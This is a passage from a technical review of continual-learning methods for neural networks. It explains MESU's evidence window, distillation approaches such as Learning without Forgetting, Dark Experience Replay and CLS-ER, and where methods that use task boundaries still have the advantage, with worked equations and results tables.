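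Zeno and colleagues reported in 2018 that the standard deviations did not collapse, even after 5,000 passes over the ordinary digits. The two results may be compatible. Weights with almost no curvature stay near their initial σ however long training lasts, and a wide network can have many of them. For the other weights, a σ that shrinks as 1/√t falls by only 29 per cent between pass 2,500 and pass 5,000, which is hard to see in a histogram. The curvature can also shrink as a network becomes confident about its training images, which slows σ's decline further.

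### MESU: a window on the past

Metaplasticity from Synaptic Uncertainty (MESU) limits how much evidence the learner accumulates. In the full derivation from 2025, Bonnet and colleagues aim for the posterior given only the last N batches. When a new batch arrives, the learner should add its evidence and remove the evidence from the batch that is no longer among the last N.

The stream no longer supplies the departing batch, so the learner can't calculate what to remove. MESU assumes that every batch in the window contributed equally. The total evidence in the window is the current precision minus the precision of the original prior, 1/σ²prior, and the departing batch's share is one Nth of that. The update becomes

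1/σ² = 1/v² + H − (1/N)(1/v² − 1/σ²prior).

The precision stops changing when the evidence gained equals the evidence removed, that is, when H = (1/N)(1/σ² − 1/σ²prior). The variance therefore settles at

σ² = 1/(NH + 1/σ²prior).

Since BGD's precision has no such limit, this is the essential difference between the two methods. For small changes, MESU's working rule for the standard deviation is

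σ ← σ − ½σ²E[gε] + σ(σ²prior − σ²)/(2Nσ²prior).

The middle term is BGD's reduction in σ, and the last one restores some of the lost uncertainty. Applying the same removal to the mean gives

μ ← μ − σ²E[g] + σ²(μprior − μ)/(Nσ²prior),

which adds a weak pull towards the prior mean to the usual gradient step.

With N = 1,000 and σprior = 0.1, a weight with H = 1 settles at a variance of 1/(1,000 + 100), or 0.00091. A weight with H = 0 stays at 1/100, or 0.01. The important weight therefore learns 11 times more slowly than the unimportant one. The table shows how these learning rates change if both weights start at σ = 0.1.

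| Batches | H = 0, with or without a window | H = 1, no window | H = 1, N = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.00091 | 0.00137 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.000099 | 0.00091 |
| 100,000 | 0.01 | 0.00001 | 0.00091 |

Without a window, the weight with H = 1 learns 1,001 times more slowly than the other after 100,000 batches, and it keeps slowing down.

Under the equal-shares assumption, evidence fades gradually rather than dropping out sharply at the end of the window. Each update removes 1/N of all the evidence, whatever its age, so a batch still has about 37 per cent of its original influence on the precision after N further batches, and 14 per cent after 2N. This is the fading sum of online elastic weight consolidation, applied at every batch with γ = 1 − 1/N.

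Because the network stays plastic, it eventually forgets old tasks. With the same N and prior, the one-weight network ends at 0.38 after 1,000 readings from A and 1,000 from B, compared with 0.196 under full accumulation. After 10,000 readings from B, it reaches 0.91, and almost no evidence from A remains. The prior mean of 0 keeps it from reaching 1.

MESU's rule closely resembles one that Aitchison and colleagues had proposed for biological synapses. In both, a weight's learning rate rises with its uncertainty, and the weight drifts back towards a prior.

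A test on animal photographs gives a first idea of how MESU performs. A small network learned to sort animals into five families, using image features from a pretrained network. Each task introduced one new species from every family. After three tasks, the MESU network was 93 per cent accurate on the first task, compared with 72 per cent for a network trained by plain gradient descent. The test included no other continual learning method.

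### A thousand passes over the same digits

Bonnet and colleagues also trained networks on the ordinary MNIST digits for 1,000 passes, one image at a time. They set σprior to 0.06 and N to 180,000 images, or three passes. The data never changed, so there was no old task to forget. Instead, they measured whether each network could still tell familiar images from unfamiliar ones.

A Bayesian network's Gaussian weight distributions can be used to tell familiar images from unfamiliar ones, by sampling several networks from them and comparing their predictions. The sampled networks should agree on a familiar image and disagree on an unfamiliar one. If every weight's standard deviation σ shrinks towards zero, the sampled networks become identical and the disagreement vanishes, even on images unlike any in the training data.

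The score was the probability that a method would assign higher uncertainty to an unfamiliar image than to a digit from the test set, so 0.5 is chance. MESU's score stayed close to 1.0. The scores of the diagonal form of FOO-VB, plain gradient descent and elastic weight consolidation fell with prolonged training. The last two have no distribution over weights, so their uncertainty had to be estimated from the output probabilities alone, which became overconfident.

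In the most informative comparison, Bonnet and colleagues compared MESU with a version in which they raised N to 10¹⁵, which in effect removes the window. Without the window, the standard deviations shrank exactly as they did in FOO-VB, so the finite window is what prevented this shrinkage in MESU.

The experiment didn't measure whether the network could still learn something new. But a preserved σ implies a preserved learning rate, and in a separate comparison over 200 tasks, MESU learned the latest tasks about as well as the first.

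### What the learner has to assume

Like BGD, MESU assumes that weights are independent. It also assumes that the curvature is roughly constant over the range of values a weight might take. In 2023, Bonnet and colleagues checked this by computing the true curvatures for a network with 100 hidden units after 100,000 updates. MESU's estimates matched them closely, and were more accurate than those of elastic weight consolidation or Synaptic Intelligence. But they compared only the curvature for each weight separately, so the result doesn't support the independence assumption. FOO-VB's gains suggest that interactions between weights matter. A window is still needed, though, because according to Bonnet and colleagues, the structured version of FOO-VB suffers even more from catastrophic remembering than the diagonal one.

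The assumption that all batches are equally informative is harder to defend. Bonnet and colleagues acknowledge that real tasks differ in size and complexity, but justify it by the simple rule it produces and by their experimental results. The problem is clearest when a stream becomes repetitive. If a robot faces a blank wall for several thousand batches, they teach it almost nothing, but each one still removes 1/N of the earlier evidence.

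The loss eventually affects the weights themselves. In the example above, a weight settled at a variance of 0.00091. If the network doesn't use that weight while the robot faces the wall, and the prior mean is zero, the weight keeps 86 per cent of its value after 1,000 batches, 37 per cent after 3,000 and 7 per cent after 5,000. No new data has contradicted the old value, and elastic weight consolidation would leave it unchanged.

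**The window** also has to suit both the stream and the network. For permuted digits, Bonnet and colleagues set N to 300,000 images to remember about five tasks of 60,000 images each. This choice relied on knowing the task length, even though the learner received no boundaries. Narrow networks did best on recent tasks with a window of roughly five tasks, while wider networks benefited from 20 or more. Someone who needs the network to remember every task may prefer no window, because FOO-VB kept a higher average accuracy than MESU over all 200 tasks.

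Other settings can also depend on the length of a task. The derivation contains no separate learning rates, and the experiments with permuted digits used none. But for a larger network trained on CIFAR photographs, Bonnet and colleagues multiplied the update of σ by 66. They say σ then adapts over roughly N/66 batches, which is about 7,600 with N at 500,000. They chose the factor so that training on the first task would last about twice that long.

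### The cost of sampling

The random networks account for most of BGD's computation. Each one requires a forward and a backward pass, so on continuous permuted MNIST, BGD with ten samples took about 12 times as long per step as plain gradient descent. With two samples it took about three times as long as plain gradient descent, and accuracy fell only from 93.4 to 92 per cent. When Zeno and colleagues trained a larger network on the ten classes of CIFAR photographs, BGD was as accurate with two samples as with ten.

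The samples don't depend on one another, so a machine with enough memory can process them in parallel. At test time, a single pass with the mean weights is enough for a prediction. Estimating uncertainty from how much sampled networks disagree still requires several of them, and Bonnet and colleagues drew 100 for each prediction in the animal test. They suggest specialised chips with naturally noisy memory cells, so that each reading of a cell would give a new random weight.

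## How can distillation work when no task ever ends?

Distillation trains a network, called the student, to match the outputs of a teacher, usually an earlier copy of itself. This preserves the network's outputs more directly than weight penalties and Bayesian learning rates, which limit how far each weight moves. With distillation, the weights can move freely as long as the outputs stay close to the teacher's.

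The learner still has to decide when to copy the student to make a new teacher. If it did this before every step, the teacher's outputs would be identical to the student's and distillation would have no effect, just as a weight anchor has no effect if it is reset at every step. With distillation, the learner must also choose the inputs on which the teacher and student should agree.

### A teacher copied at the boundary

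Li and Hoiem (2016), in *Learning without Forgetting*, consider an image classifier that has to learn new classes after its old training images have gone. When a new task begins, their method goes through three steps:

1. Run every new image through the old network and record the probabilities it gives to the old classes.
2. Add output units for the new classes and train only these until they converge.
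3. Train the whole network on the new images, with a loss for the new labels and a second loss for departures from the recorded probabilities.

The second loss is

−Σᵢ yᵢ log ŷᵢ,

where yᵢ is the recorded probability of old class i and ŷᵢ is the current one. Before comparing them, the method softens both sets of probabilities by raising each one to the power 1/T and rescaling the results so that they add up to 1. With T = 2, the value Li and Hoiem used, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 become 0.75 and 0.25. This gives more weight to the small probabilities, which carry information about the similarities between classes. Other reasonable losses worked almost as well.

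The recorded answers needn't be correct. An animal classifier has no right answer for a photograph of a bus, but reproducing its old response to the bus helps preserve the features it uses for animals.

The method depends on the boundary because it has to record the network's responses before training on the new images changes the network. *An Introduction to Lifelong Supervised Learning* (2022) instead describes saving a copy of the model from the previous task as the teacher. The two are equivalent because a frozen copy always gives the same response to the same image.

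### Which images should the teacher and student agree on?

Learning without Forgetting uses the new task's images in place of the old ones, and Li and Hoiem acknowledge that these may represent the old task poorly. Zhuo, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Prior-Free Continual Learning with Unlabeled Data in the Wild*, measured how much this matters. They trained networks on sequences of image classes and tested them on all the classes together, without telling them which task each image came from. The table gives final accuracy in per cent. Tiny ImageNet is a set of small photographs in 200 classes.

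| Protection | CIFAR-10, 5 tasks | CIFAR-100, 5 tasks | Tiny ImageNet, 10 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6 | 17.3 | 7.9 |
| Distillation on current images | 20.7 | 30.4 | 19.2 |
| Distillation on current and unrelated images | 60.9 | 43.7 | 14.8 |
| Replay from 500 stored images | 57.7 | 28.0 | 10.0 |

On CIFAR-10, distillation on the current images barely helped, but on the other two datasets it beat replay. The number of classes per task may explain the difference. The gain over no protection was 1 percentage point with two classes per task, 4 points in a further test with ten, and 11 to 13 points with twenty. A more varied set of images probably preserves more of the teacher's behaviour.

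The unrelated images came from a general photograph collection and had no labels. On CIFAR-10, adding them tripled the accuracy. The teacher may not account for all of that gain, because mixing the two kinds of image in each batch also corrected a problem in the network's normalisation layers, which otherwise adjust to the current task alone. On Tiny ImageNet, the unrelated images lowered accuracy. Keeping only those on which the teacher's and student's outputs differed most brought it back to 18.8 per cent, about the same as without any unrelated images.

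Zhuo and colleagues call their method "prior-free" because it needs no task identities or stored examples. But it still depends on task boundaries, because it compares the network with a frozen copy from before the current task and switches distillation off for the last five batches of each task. A learner without boundaries has to replace the frozen copy, for example with a chain of slower networks, a store of past outputs or a running average of its own weights.

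### A chain of policies

The beaker chain's penalty, ½ Σₖ gₖ‖Uₖ − Uₖ₊₁‖², keeps each copy Uₖ of the network's weights close to its neighbours. In reinforcement learning, each copy has a policy πₖ, which gives the probability of each action in each situation. Kaplanis and colleagues built policy consolidation by replacing the distance between neighbouring sets of weights with a distance between neighbouring policies:

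L(π₁) + E[Σₖ gₖ D(πₖ ‖ πₖ₊₁)].

Here L is the ordinary loss for the policy that controls the agent, and E is an average over the situations that the agent currently meets. D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(a) log[p(a)/q(a)], summed over the actions a.

If one policy chooses between two actions with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and its neighbour chooses each with probability 0.5, the divergence is 0.9 log 1.8 + 0.1 log 0.2, or 0.37. If both policies give the same probabilities, the divergence is zero, however different their weights are.

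The agents in the experiments controlled simulated bodies, whose actions vary continuously, so an integral replaces the sum. For two bell curves with the same standard deviation s, the divergence is the squared difference between their means, divided by 2s². The penalty is therefore still quadratic in this case, but measures differences in actions instead of weights.

The deeper networks also have to change more slowly. Policy consolidation slows them with a penalty taken from proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that limits how much a policy can change in one update. One version of PPO penalises the KL divergence between the policy before and after the update. Kaplanis and colleagues applied this penalty to every network in the chain, with strength βωᵏ⁻¹ for network k. With β = 0.5, ω = 4 and eight networks, the strength rises from 0.5 for the visible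 policy to 8,192 for the deepest network.

The complete objective has a reward term for the visible policy, a penalty on how much each network changes and a penalty on how much neighbouring networks differ. Each hidden network both learns from its neighbours and teaches them. The agent stores no old experience, so its only protection against forgetting comes from these teachers. As in Learning without Forgetting, they protect behaviour only on current inputs.

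### Walking, switching and wrestling

In the first experiment, agents alternated between two similar tasks, such as controlling a humanoid with small legs and one with big legs. The task changed every million steps over a total of 20 million, and the agents received no signal when it changed and no label identifying it. Across three pairs of tasks, agents with policy consolidation did better on average than any comparison agent. On the humanoid tasks, none of the comparison agents learned both, while the agent with policy consolidation kept improving on each.

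The second experiment trained agents on a single task for 20 or 50 million steps. Even on one task, the situations an agent meets change as its policy improves. Policy consolidation did at least as well as the comparison agents on every task, and its results on the humanoid varied very little between runs.

In the third experiment, simulated four-legged robots wrestled in a sumo ring. Each agent trained for 600 million steps against the latest version of itself. Researchers usually include older versions as opponents, because an agent that trains only against its latest version can forget how to beat earlier strategies. The final agent with policy consolidation still beat almost all its earlier versions, losing narrowly to a few from late in training. Several comparison agents lost to a substantial share of theirs. In direct matches between agents with equal amounts of training, policy consolidation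 was weaker than some rivals at first. By the end it led all of them on average, though its lead over the closest one was small.

The experiments compared the policy chain only with variants of PPO, not with elastic weight consolidation, replay or the original beaker chain. They therefore support the claim that a memory over many timescales works better than a limit on the latest update. They don't show that the policy chain can match a task-aware penalty, which could have used the known switches in the alternating test, or that distance between policies works better than distance between weights. Each single-agent result also comes from only three runs.

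Another test casts doubt on whether the deeper networks preserve old skills intact. Kaplanis and colleagues let each hidden network control one of the two humanoids at various stages of training. Every network's performance dropped soon after training switched to the other humanoid, and the visible network almost always did best. The researchers point out that training matches the networks' individual actions in situations that the visible policy reaches, not whole sequences of movement. When a hidden network is in control, it can soon reach situations in which it was never trained to match the neighbouring networks.

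The chain's longest timescale mattered more than the number of networks. Reducing the chain from eight networks to four or two while covering the same range hurt performance much less than keeping eight and shortening the range. The agent coped with slower switching between the humanoids but struggled with much faster switching. One possible reason is that a single network can't easily represent both policies unless it also receives the task identity.

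### Storing the teacher's answers

A learner that keeps some old examples can store the teacher's answers to them and discard the teacher. Buzzega, Boschini and colleagues (2020), in *Dark Experience for General Continual Learning*, call this Dark Experience Replay (DER). When an example x arrives, the network computes its outputs z, and the learner may store the pair (x, z) in a buffer. It then trains on

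loss on the current batch + α E‖z − h(x)‖²,

where h(x) is the network's current output for a stored input, α is the strength and E is an average over the buffer. The outputs are the raw scores that the network later converts into probabilities.

Suppose the stored outputs for an image are (2.0, 0.5), the current outputs are (1.0, 1.5) and α is 0.5. The differences are 1.0 and −1.0, so their squares add up to 2.0, and multiplying by α gives a penalty of 1.0. The network's probability for the first class has fallen from 82 to 38 per cent. The penalty pushes the first output up and the second down until they return to 2.0 and 0.5. Ordinary replay with the label "first class" pushes them in the same directions but has no natural stopping point, because raising the first output further above the second always reduces its loss.

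Storing the outputs takes little memory, since a CIFAR-10 image contains 3,072 numbers and its outputs add ten more. Training takes about as long as it does with ordinary replay.

The learner must choose which examples to store without knowing when tasks begin or how long the stream will last. DER uses reservoir sampling, which works as follows for a buffer with room for M examples:

1. Store the first M examples.
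2. When the nth example arrives after that, store it with probability M/n.
3. If it is stored, let it replace a randomly chosen example in the buffer.

An example already in the buffer has a chance of M/n × 1/M = 1/n of being replaced at this step. If each earlier example had a chance of M/(n − 1) of being in the buffer before this step, its chance afterwards is M/(n − 1) × (n − 1)/n = M/n, the same as for the new one. The buffer therefore remains a fair sample of the whole stream, so it also reproduces the stream's imbalances. A task that makes up 1 per cent of the stream will get about two places in a buffer of 200.

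Since an example can enter the buffer at any time, its stored outputs may come from a network that has only partly learned the task. Buzzega and colleagues found that this did no harm, but they also proposed DER++, which adds the ordinary loss on the stored examples' true labels. The labels help when a sudden change in the data leaves the stored outputs biased towards earlier tasks.

### Do the old examples or the old outputs do the work?

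DER and plain replay can use buffers of the same size, so comparing them isolates the value of the stored outputs. The table gives final accuracy in per cent on CIFAR-10, split into five tasks, without task identity at test time. The networks trained for 50 passes over each task.

| Method | 200 stored images | 500 stored images | 5,120 stored images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain replay | 44.8 | 57.7 | 82.5 |
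| DER | 61.9 | 70.5 | 83.8 |
| DER++ | 64.9 | 72.7 | 85.2 |

Accuracy was 19.6 per cent both without protection and with Learning without Forgetting, which was given the task boundaries. With 200 images, replaying the examples with their labels added 25 points, and using stored outputs instead of the labels added another 17. With 5,120 images, the outputs added little more than one point. Most of the gain came from replaying the old examples, and the outputs helped most when there were few examples.

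Buzzega and colleagues also trained new networks from scratch on only the contents of each method's buffer. Training on DER's buffer gave higher accuracy than training on plain replay's, especially when the buffers were small. The stored outputs must therefore contain useful information beyond the labels. Some of DER's advantage may also come from matching these outputs on randomly cropped and flipped versions of each image, which teaches the network to give consistent answers under small changes.

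The advantage also shrank when the networks trained on each image only once. With 200 stored images, it fell from 20 points to 4, with DER++ at 41.9 per cent and plain replay at 37.6. The smaller gap is more relevant to a learner that receives each example once. Stored outputs may help more when a network makes many passes over a task because it has more opportunity to memorise the labels of a small buffer.

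Recording the outputs at a task boundary wasn't necessary. An earlier method, Function Distance Regularisation, also stores examples with the network's outputs, but it records the outputs at the end of each task. It reached only 30.9 per cent with 200 images.

Buzzega and colleagues created MNIST-360 to test learners where boundaries are hard to define. The stream shows two consecutive digits at a time, such as 0s and 1s, while the images gradually rotate. The next digit then replaces the lower of the two, so 1s and 2s follow. This combines sudden changes of class with continuous drift. The stream goes through the nine pairs three times and shows each image only once. It leaves out the digit 9 because a rotated 9 looks like a 6. The table gives final accuracy in per cent.

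| Method | 200 stored images | 500 stored images | 1,000 stored images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain replay | 49.3 | 65.0 | 75.2 |
| DER | 55.2 | 69.1 | 76.0 |
| DER++ | 54.2 | 69.6 | 76.0 |

Training without protection reached 19.1 per cent, and training on all the data in shuffled order reached 83.0 per cent. Again, the replayed examples account for most of the improvement. The stored outputs add about 6 points at first, but less than 1 as the buffer grows.

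### Fast and slow averages as teachers

Stored outputs never change, so they can go out of date. *Learning Fast, Learning Slow* (Arani, Sarfraz and Zonooz, 2022) gives the example of a class that first appears with 20 images and returns later with 200. DER continues to train on outputs from when the network had seen only the first 20 images. A teacher that improves during training could supply better targets for the same stored images.

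One way to obtain such a teacher is to average the student's weights over time. *Mean teachers are better role models* (Tarvainen and Valpola, 2017) introduced this for training with few labels. An earlier method averaged the network's predictions for each example, but could update each average only once per pass through the data. An average of the weights can be updated after every training step, so it also suits a stream in which an example may appear only once.

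Arani and colleagues' method, CLS-ER, keeps two averaged copies of the network. The "plastic" copy follows the working network quickly, and the "stable" copy follows it slowly. Each training step has five parts:

1. Take a batch from the stream and another from a buffer of stored images and labels.
2. Run the stored images through both averaged copies. For each image, choose the outputs of whichever copy gives the correct label the higher probability.
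3. Train the working network on the labels of both batches, with a penalty on the squared distance between its outputs and the chosen ones for the stored images.
4. Update each averaged copy with a fixed probability, which is higher for the plastic copy.
5. Update the buffer by reservoir sampling.

The choice of teacher in the second part replaces the task identity. The plastic copy usually performs better on recent tasks and the stable copy on older ones, and the stored label is enough to choose between them. The stable copy makes the predictions at test time.

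CLS-ER gained most on long or difficult streams with small buffers. With 200 stored images, it reached 23.5 per cent accuracy on Tiny ImageNet, compared with 11.0 for DER++ and 8.5 for plain replay. On MNIST-360 it reached 66.4 per cent, 12 points above DER++. On CIFAR-10 it led DER++ by only 1 to 3 points.

### How much does averaging do by itself?

These gains could come from distillation or from weight averaging itself. The averaged copies act as teachers during training, but one of them also replaces the working network at test time. Averaging the weights smooths out the noise of recent steps, so that copy may score better even without being used as a teacher.

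Arani and colleagues report the accuracy of all three networks on each of the five CIFAR-10 tasks, using a buffer of 500 images. After the last task, mean accuracy was 63.9 per cent for the working network, 71.9 for the plastic copy and 74.4 for the stable copy. Plain replay reached 57.7 per cent with the same buffer. The stable copy therefore beat plain replay by about 17 points, but the working network, which learned from the teachers, beat it by only about 6. The other 10 or so points come from using the averaged network to make predictions. The effects of teaching and averaging aren't fully separate, since the stable copy is an average of networks that had teachers. But the working network also scored well below DER++, which reached 72.7 per cent without averaging.

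The stable copy retains earlier tasks better than the working network but learns new ones more slowly. On the first task, it scored 77.5 per cent and the working network 51.1. On the latest task, it scored 78.6 per cent and the working network 97.8.

Soutif-Cormerais, Carta and Van de Weijer (2023), in *Improving Online Continual Learning Performance and Stability with Temporal Ensembles*, tested weight averaging without a teacher. They trained networks with several forms of replay and kept a running average of the weights, which they used only for testing. On 100 classes of photographs from Mini-ImageNet, divided into 20 tasks, this raised the accuracy of plain replay from 26.2 to 36.3 per cent. Averaging still added 5 points when the same data arrived in shuffled order, so about half of the gain is unrelated to forgetting. On CIFAR-10, with only five tasks, the gain was about one point.

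The average also reduced the temporary drops in accuracy known as the stability gap. Soutif-Cormerais and colleagues measured this with a worst-case score, which combines accuracy on the current task with the lowest accuracy on each earlier task since the network learned it. On Mini-ImageNet, the average raised the score for plain replay from 11.0 to 34.2 per cent.

Momentum distillation in online learning uses a single running average of the weights as the teacher during training. The student matches the teacher's outputs while it learns from the current batch and replayed examples. In the one-weight network, the output is the weight, so matching the outputs of an averaged teacher is the same as applying a weight penalty with a moving-average anchor. Without replay, the teacher only delays the network's forgetting. If the learner also replays readings from task A, with the same total weight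 in the loss as the readings from task B, the network settles at 0.2, the best value for both tasks together. It would settle there without a teacher too, because the average eventually catches up with the weight and the penalty disappears.

In this simple case, the replayed data determines the weight's final value, and the teacher affects only the path to it. The path matters more in a large network, which can converge to many different solutions and may never converge while the stream keeps changing. Crediting a gain to momentum distillation still requires comparison with a run that uses the same replay and the same averaging at test time, but no distillation loss.

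An averaged teacher still depends on task length. Soutif-Cormerais and colleagues found that the best decay for the average differed between replay methods on the same stream. They call for an average that covers several past tasks regardless of how many training steps each one takes.

Koh, Seo and colleagues argue in *Online Boundary-Free Continual Learning by Scheduled Data Prior* (2023) that without task boundaries, it isn't obvious when to preserve past knowledge or which knowledge to preserve. Their method transfers earlier knowledge to the current network on a schedule and uses the data to set the balance between past and present in the loss. They tested it on a stream built from Gaussian distributions, on a periodic version in which earlier data returns, and on ordinary separate tasks. It outperformed earlier methods by large margins on four image datasets, including ImageNet. Because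 these comparisons are between complete methods, they show that the combination works but not how much the transferred knowledge and the data each contribute.

### When the teacher makes replay worse

El Gorrim (2025), in *FSC-Net*, reports a direct comparison in which distillation did harm. FSC-Net has a fast network that learns each new task and a slow network that consolidates. While a task is under way, the slow network updates once every ten batches, learning partly from the labels and partly from the fast network's outputs. When the task ends, the slow network makes two passes over a buffer with 200 examples from each task so far. El Gorrim varied the loss in this last phase,

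(1 − λ) × loss on the true labels + λ × distillation from the fast network.

The phase is plain replay when λ = 0 and gives labels and teacher equal weight when λ = 0.5. The table gives the slow network's mean accuracy (%) over all tasks.

| Dataset | Plain replay | Replay with distillation | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split MNIST, 10 runs | 91.46 | 90.20 | 1.26 |
| Split CIFAR-10, 5 runs | 33.31 | 31.55 | 1.76 |

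The difference on MNIST is statistically significant (p = 0.021). The difference on CIFAR-10 is not quite significant (p = 0.065). Another table in the same paper gives 32.62 per cent for distillation, which would reduce the CIFAR-10 difference to 0.69 points.

El Gorrim's explanation is that the fast network is biased towards the latest task. Its final accuracy on CIFAR-10 supports this, at 82 per cent on images from the last task but only 4 per cent on those from the first. As the teacher, it gave the slow network wrong answers for almost every stored image from the first task, even though the buffer contained the correct labels. DER avoids this by storing outputs from when each example was new, and CLS-ER by using whichever averaged copy does better on each example.

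The form of the loss also puts distillation at a disadvantage here. Raising λ to 0.5 halves the weight on the true labels, whereas DER++ and CLS-ER keep the label loss at full weight and add the teacher's loss to it. The result is therefore evidence against learning from a forgetful teacher in place of labels, but it provides little evidence about using a good teacher alongside them.

FSC-Net isn't task-free either, although El Gorrim describes it as working without task boundaries. The slow network's replay phase begins when a task ends, so on a continuous stream the method would need another rule for when to pause and replay.

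## Where do task-aware methods still have the advantage?

Task-aware methods have the clearest advantage when the network receives the task identity at test time. Receiving it during training can also help, although a task-free learner can often infer it from the labels. The evidence is mixed on whether knowing only the task boundaries helps, and many comparisons also differ in memory, computation, output layers or tuning.

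### Two hundred tasks in a small network

Scrambled handwritten digits are a fairly clean test of the effect of task boundaries. Every task has the same ten answers, so the network can use one set of outputs for all of them and doesn't need the task identity at test time. Bonnet and colleagues trained networks on 200 such tasks, with one pass through each task and one image per update. The networks had only 50 hidden units, or about 40,000 weights, so they had little capacity to retain old tasks while learning new ones.

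MESU, the Bayesian method that limits its evidence to a moving window, was trained without task boundaries, while online EWC and Synaptic Intelligence were given all of them. At the end of training, MESU reached 91.37 per cent accuracy on the about five tasks its window covered, compared with 88.5 per cent for online EWC and 87.0 per cent for Synaptic Intelligence.

The comparison favoured MESU in two ways. These scores cover only the tasks inside its window, whereas Bonnet and colleagues tuned online EWC and Synaptic Intelligence for accuracy on the first ten tasks. MESU also ran ten sampled networks for every image, while the other methods ran one. However, it stored two numbers for each weight, compared with three for online EWC. The ranking might change with equal computation and tuning, but a method that doesn't use task boundaries was at least competitive.

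The same experiment included EWC Stream, a version of EWC that doesn't use task boundaries. It treats every image as a separate task, so it updates the importances and the anchor after each one. It forgot old tasks severely, as plain gradient descent did.

This failure occurs because an anchor that moves after every image stays so close to the current weights that it exerts almost no pull. The importances probably faded too quickly as well. Bonnet and colleagues used a fading factor of 0.2 for both online EWC and EWC Stream. If this factor multiplies the earlier importances at each update, as in the original online EWC, an image keeps 20 per cent of its influence after one more image and 0.03 per cent after five. In online EWC, the same factor applies only once every 60,000 images.

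EWC Stream is therefore a weak stand-in for EWC without boundaries. Bonnet and colleagues call it naive, and they describe a hyperparameter search for online EWC but not for EWC Stream. When Zeno and colleagues updated online EWC at every batch, it still clearly beat plain gradient descent. A version with a slowly moving anchor would be an even stronger baseline.

Bonnet and colleagues also tested MESU on photographs. A larger network first learned the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and then ten tasks of ten classes each from CIFAR-100. MESU had a higher average accuracy than EWC and Synaptic Intelligence, and it beat both on eight of the eleven tasks. But every method had a separate set of outputs for each task and used the right set in both training and testing, so MESU's output layer needed the task identity throughout, even though its rule for changing the weights didn't need task boundaries.

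Utility-based perturbed gradient descent, which Elsayed and Mahmood introduced in 2024, also works without task boundaries. It estimates how much the loss would rise if a weight were removed, makes smaller changes to useful weights and adds noise to the others so that they can still learn. According to Leon's review of earlier work in *Unipolar Neuron Networks Trained by Recirculation for Reward-Based Continual Learning*, it performed at least as well as EWC and Synaptic Intelligence.

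### Short training favours the methods with boundaries

The length of training can determine which method is most accurate. Zeno and colleagues compared Bayesian Gradient Descent (BGD), which receives no task boundaries, with two methods that do, Synaptic Intelligence and Variational Continual Learning (a Bayesian method that adopts a new prior each time the task changes). With 300 passes over each scrambled-digit task, all three performed about equally well. With 20 passes, Synaptic Intelligence was the most accurate.

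BGD may need longer training because it computes its gradients at the old weights instead of the new ones. Zeno and colleagues warn that this can slow learning when the weights are far from a solution. Long training also takes a lot of computation because BGD samples several networks at every step. Neither 20 nor 300 passes are possible on a stream where each example appears only once.

Another test used short training and covered all three standard scenarios. In the class-incremental version, each scrambling of the ten digits counts as ten new classes, so the network also has to recognise which task an image comes from. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

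| Method | Uses boundaries | Task-incremental | Domain-incremental | Class-incremental |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient descent | No | 94.7 | 84.6 | 12.8 |
| Adagrad | No | 94.8 | 92.0 | 29.1 |
| BGD | No | 95.8 | 84.4 | 84.8 |
| Online EWC | Yes | 95.2 | 92.5 | 42.6 |
| Synaptic Intelligence | Yes | 96.3 | 93.9 | 58.5 |
| Memory Aware Synapses | Yes | 96.7 | 94.1 | 50.8 |

The domain-incremental column best shows how much boundaries help. In that column, BGD did no better than plain gradient descent and trailed Synaptic Intelligence by more than nine points. But Adagrad, which also ignores boundaries, came within about half a point of online EWC and two points of Synaptic Intelligence, so the missing boundaries can't explain most of BGD's deficit.

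In the class-incremental column, BGD instead scores 26 points higher than Synaptic Intelligence. Both gaps may partly reflect how thoroughly each group tuned its methods, because Zeno and colleagues ran only BGD themselves and took the other scores from an earlier benchmark by Hsu and colleagues.

In another experiment, networks learned five image collections in turn: handwritten digits, printed letters, clothing, house numbers and the CIFAR-10 photographs. Each collection had its own output layer. After training on all five, BGD had an average accuracy of 81.4 per cent, compared with 83.0 per cent for a method that adds one quadratic penalty per task, much like the original EWC. These averages may not show differences in what each method retained.

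On the first four collections, the penalty method averaged 90.4 per cent and BGD 85.2. On the last, BGD reached 66.0 per cent and the penalty method 53.3. The penalty method, which uses task boundaries, protected old knowledge better but lost much more plasticity. On average, versions of the penalty that also account for interactions between weights improved on the simpler penalty in both retention and plasticity, reaching about 59 per cent on the last collection and 85 per cent overall.

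### The labels trick

Knowing the task during training is most useful when each task has its own classes, because the labels then reveal the task. Zeno and colleagues use this by training only the outputs for digits in the current batch, which they call the "labels trick".

The trick works because ordinary training damages the outputs for absent digits. The network turns its ten output scores into probabilities that add up to 1. For each score, the gradient of the loss is the digit's probability, minus 1 if that digit is the correct answer. Suppose the network sees a 2 and gives probabilities of 0.5 to 2, 0.2 to 3 and 0.3 to 1. The gradients are −0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, so training raises the score for 2 and lowers the scores for 3 and 1.

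Lowering the score for 1 is correct for this image. But if no 1s appear for thousands of steps, no update raises that score again, and the network eventually stops predicting 1 even for images of a 1. With the labels trick, the network computes probabilities over 2 and 3 alone, which gives 0.71 and 0.29. The gradients for their scores are −0.29 and 0.29, and the gradient for the score of 1 is zero.

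The table shows the effect on class-incremental Split MNIST, with four passes over each task. At test time, the network still has to choose among all ten digits without knowing the task.

| Method | Accuracy with all outputs trained (%) | Accuracy with the labels trick (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient descent | 19.46 | 52.71 |
| Adam | 19.71 | 37.52 |
| EWC | 19.80 | 37.98 |
| Synaptic Intelligence | 19.67 | 58.44 |
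| Memory Aware Synapses | 19.52 | 60.43 |
| BGD | 19.64 | 46.34 |

Without the trick, all the methods score about the same, because every network recognises little beyond the last two digits. With it, Synaptic Intelligence and Memory Aware Synapses beat plain gradient descent by about six and eight points, while BGD falls six points behind it. EWC does hardly better than Adam, which has no protection against forgetting. The two best methods both use task boundaries, but training was again short, at four passes per task, which seems to suit BGD poorly.

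The choice of outputs matters far more here than the choice of protection. The trick alone adds 33 points to plain gradient descent, so a comparison in which only one method used it would mostly measure the trick's effect. Researchers sometimes use an expanding output layer instead, which includes every class seen so far, but training on 2s and 3s still lowers the scores for 0 and 1. Van de Ven and colleagues found little difference between an expanding layer and one that used all the outputs from the start.

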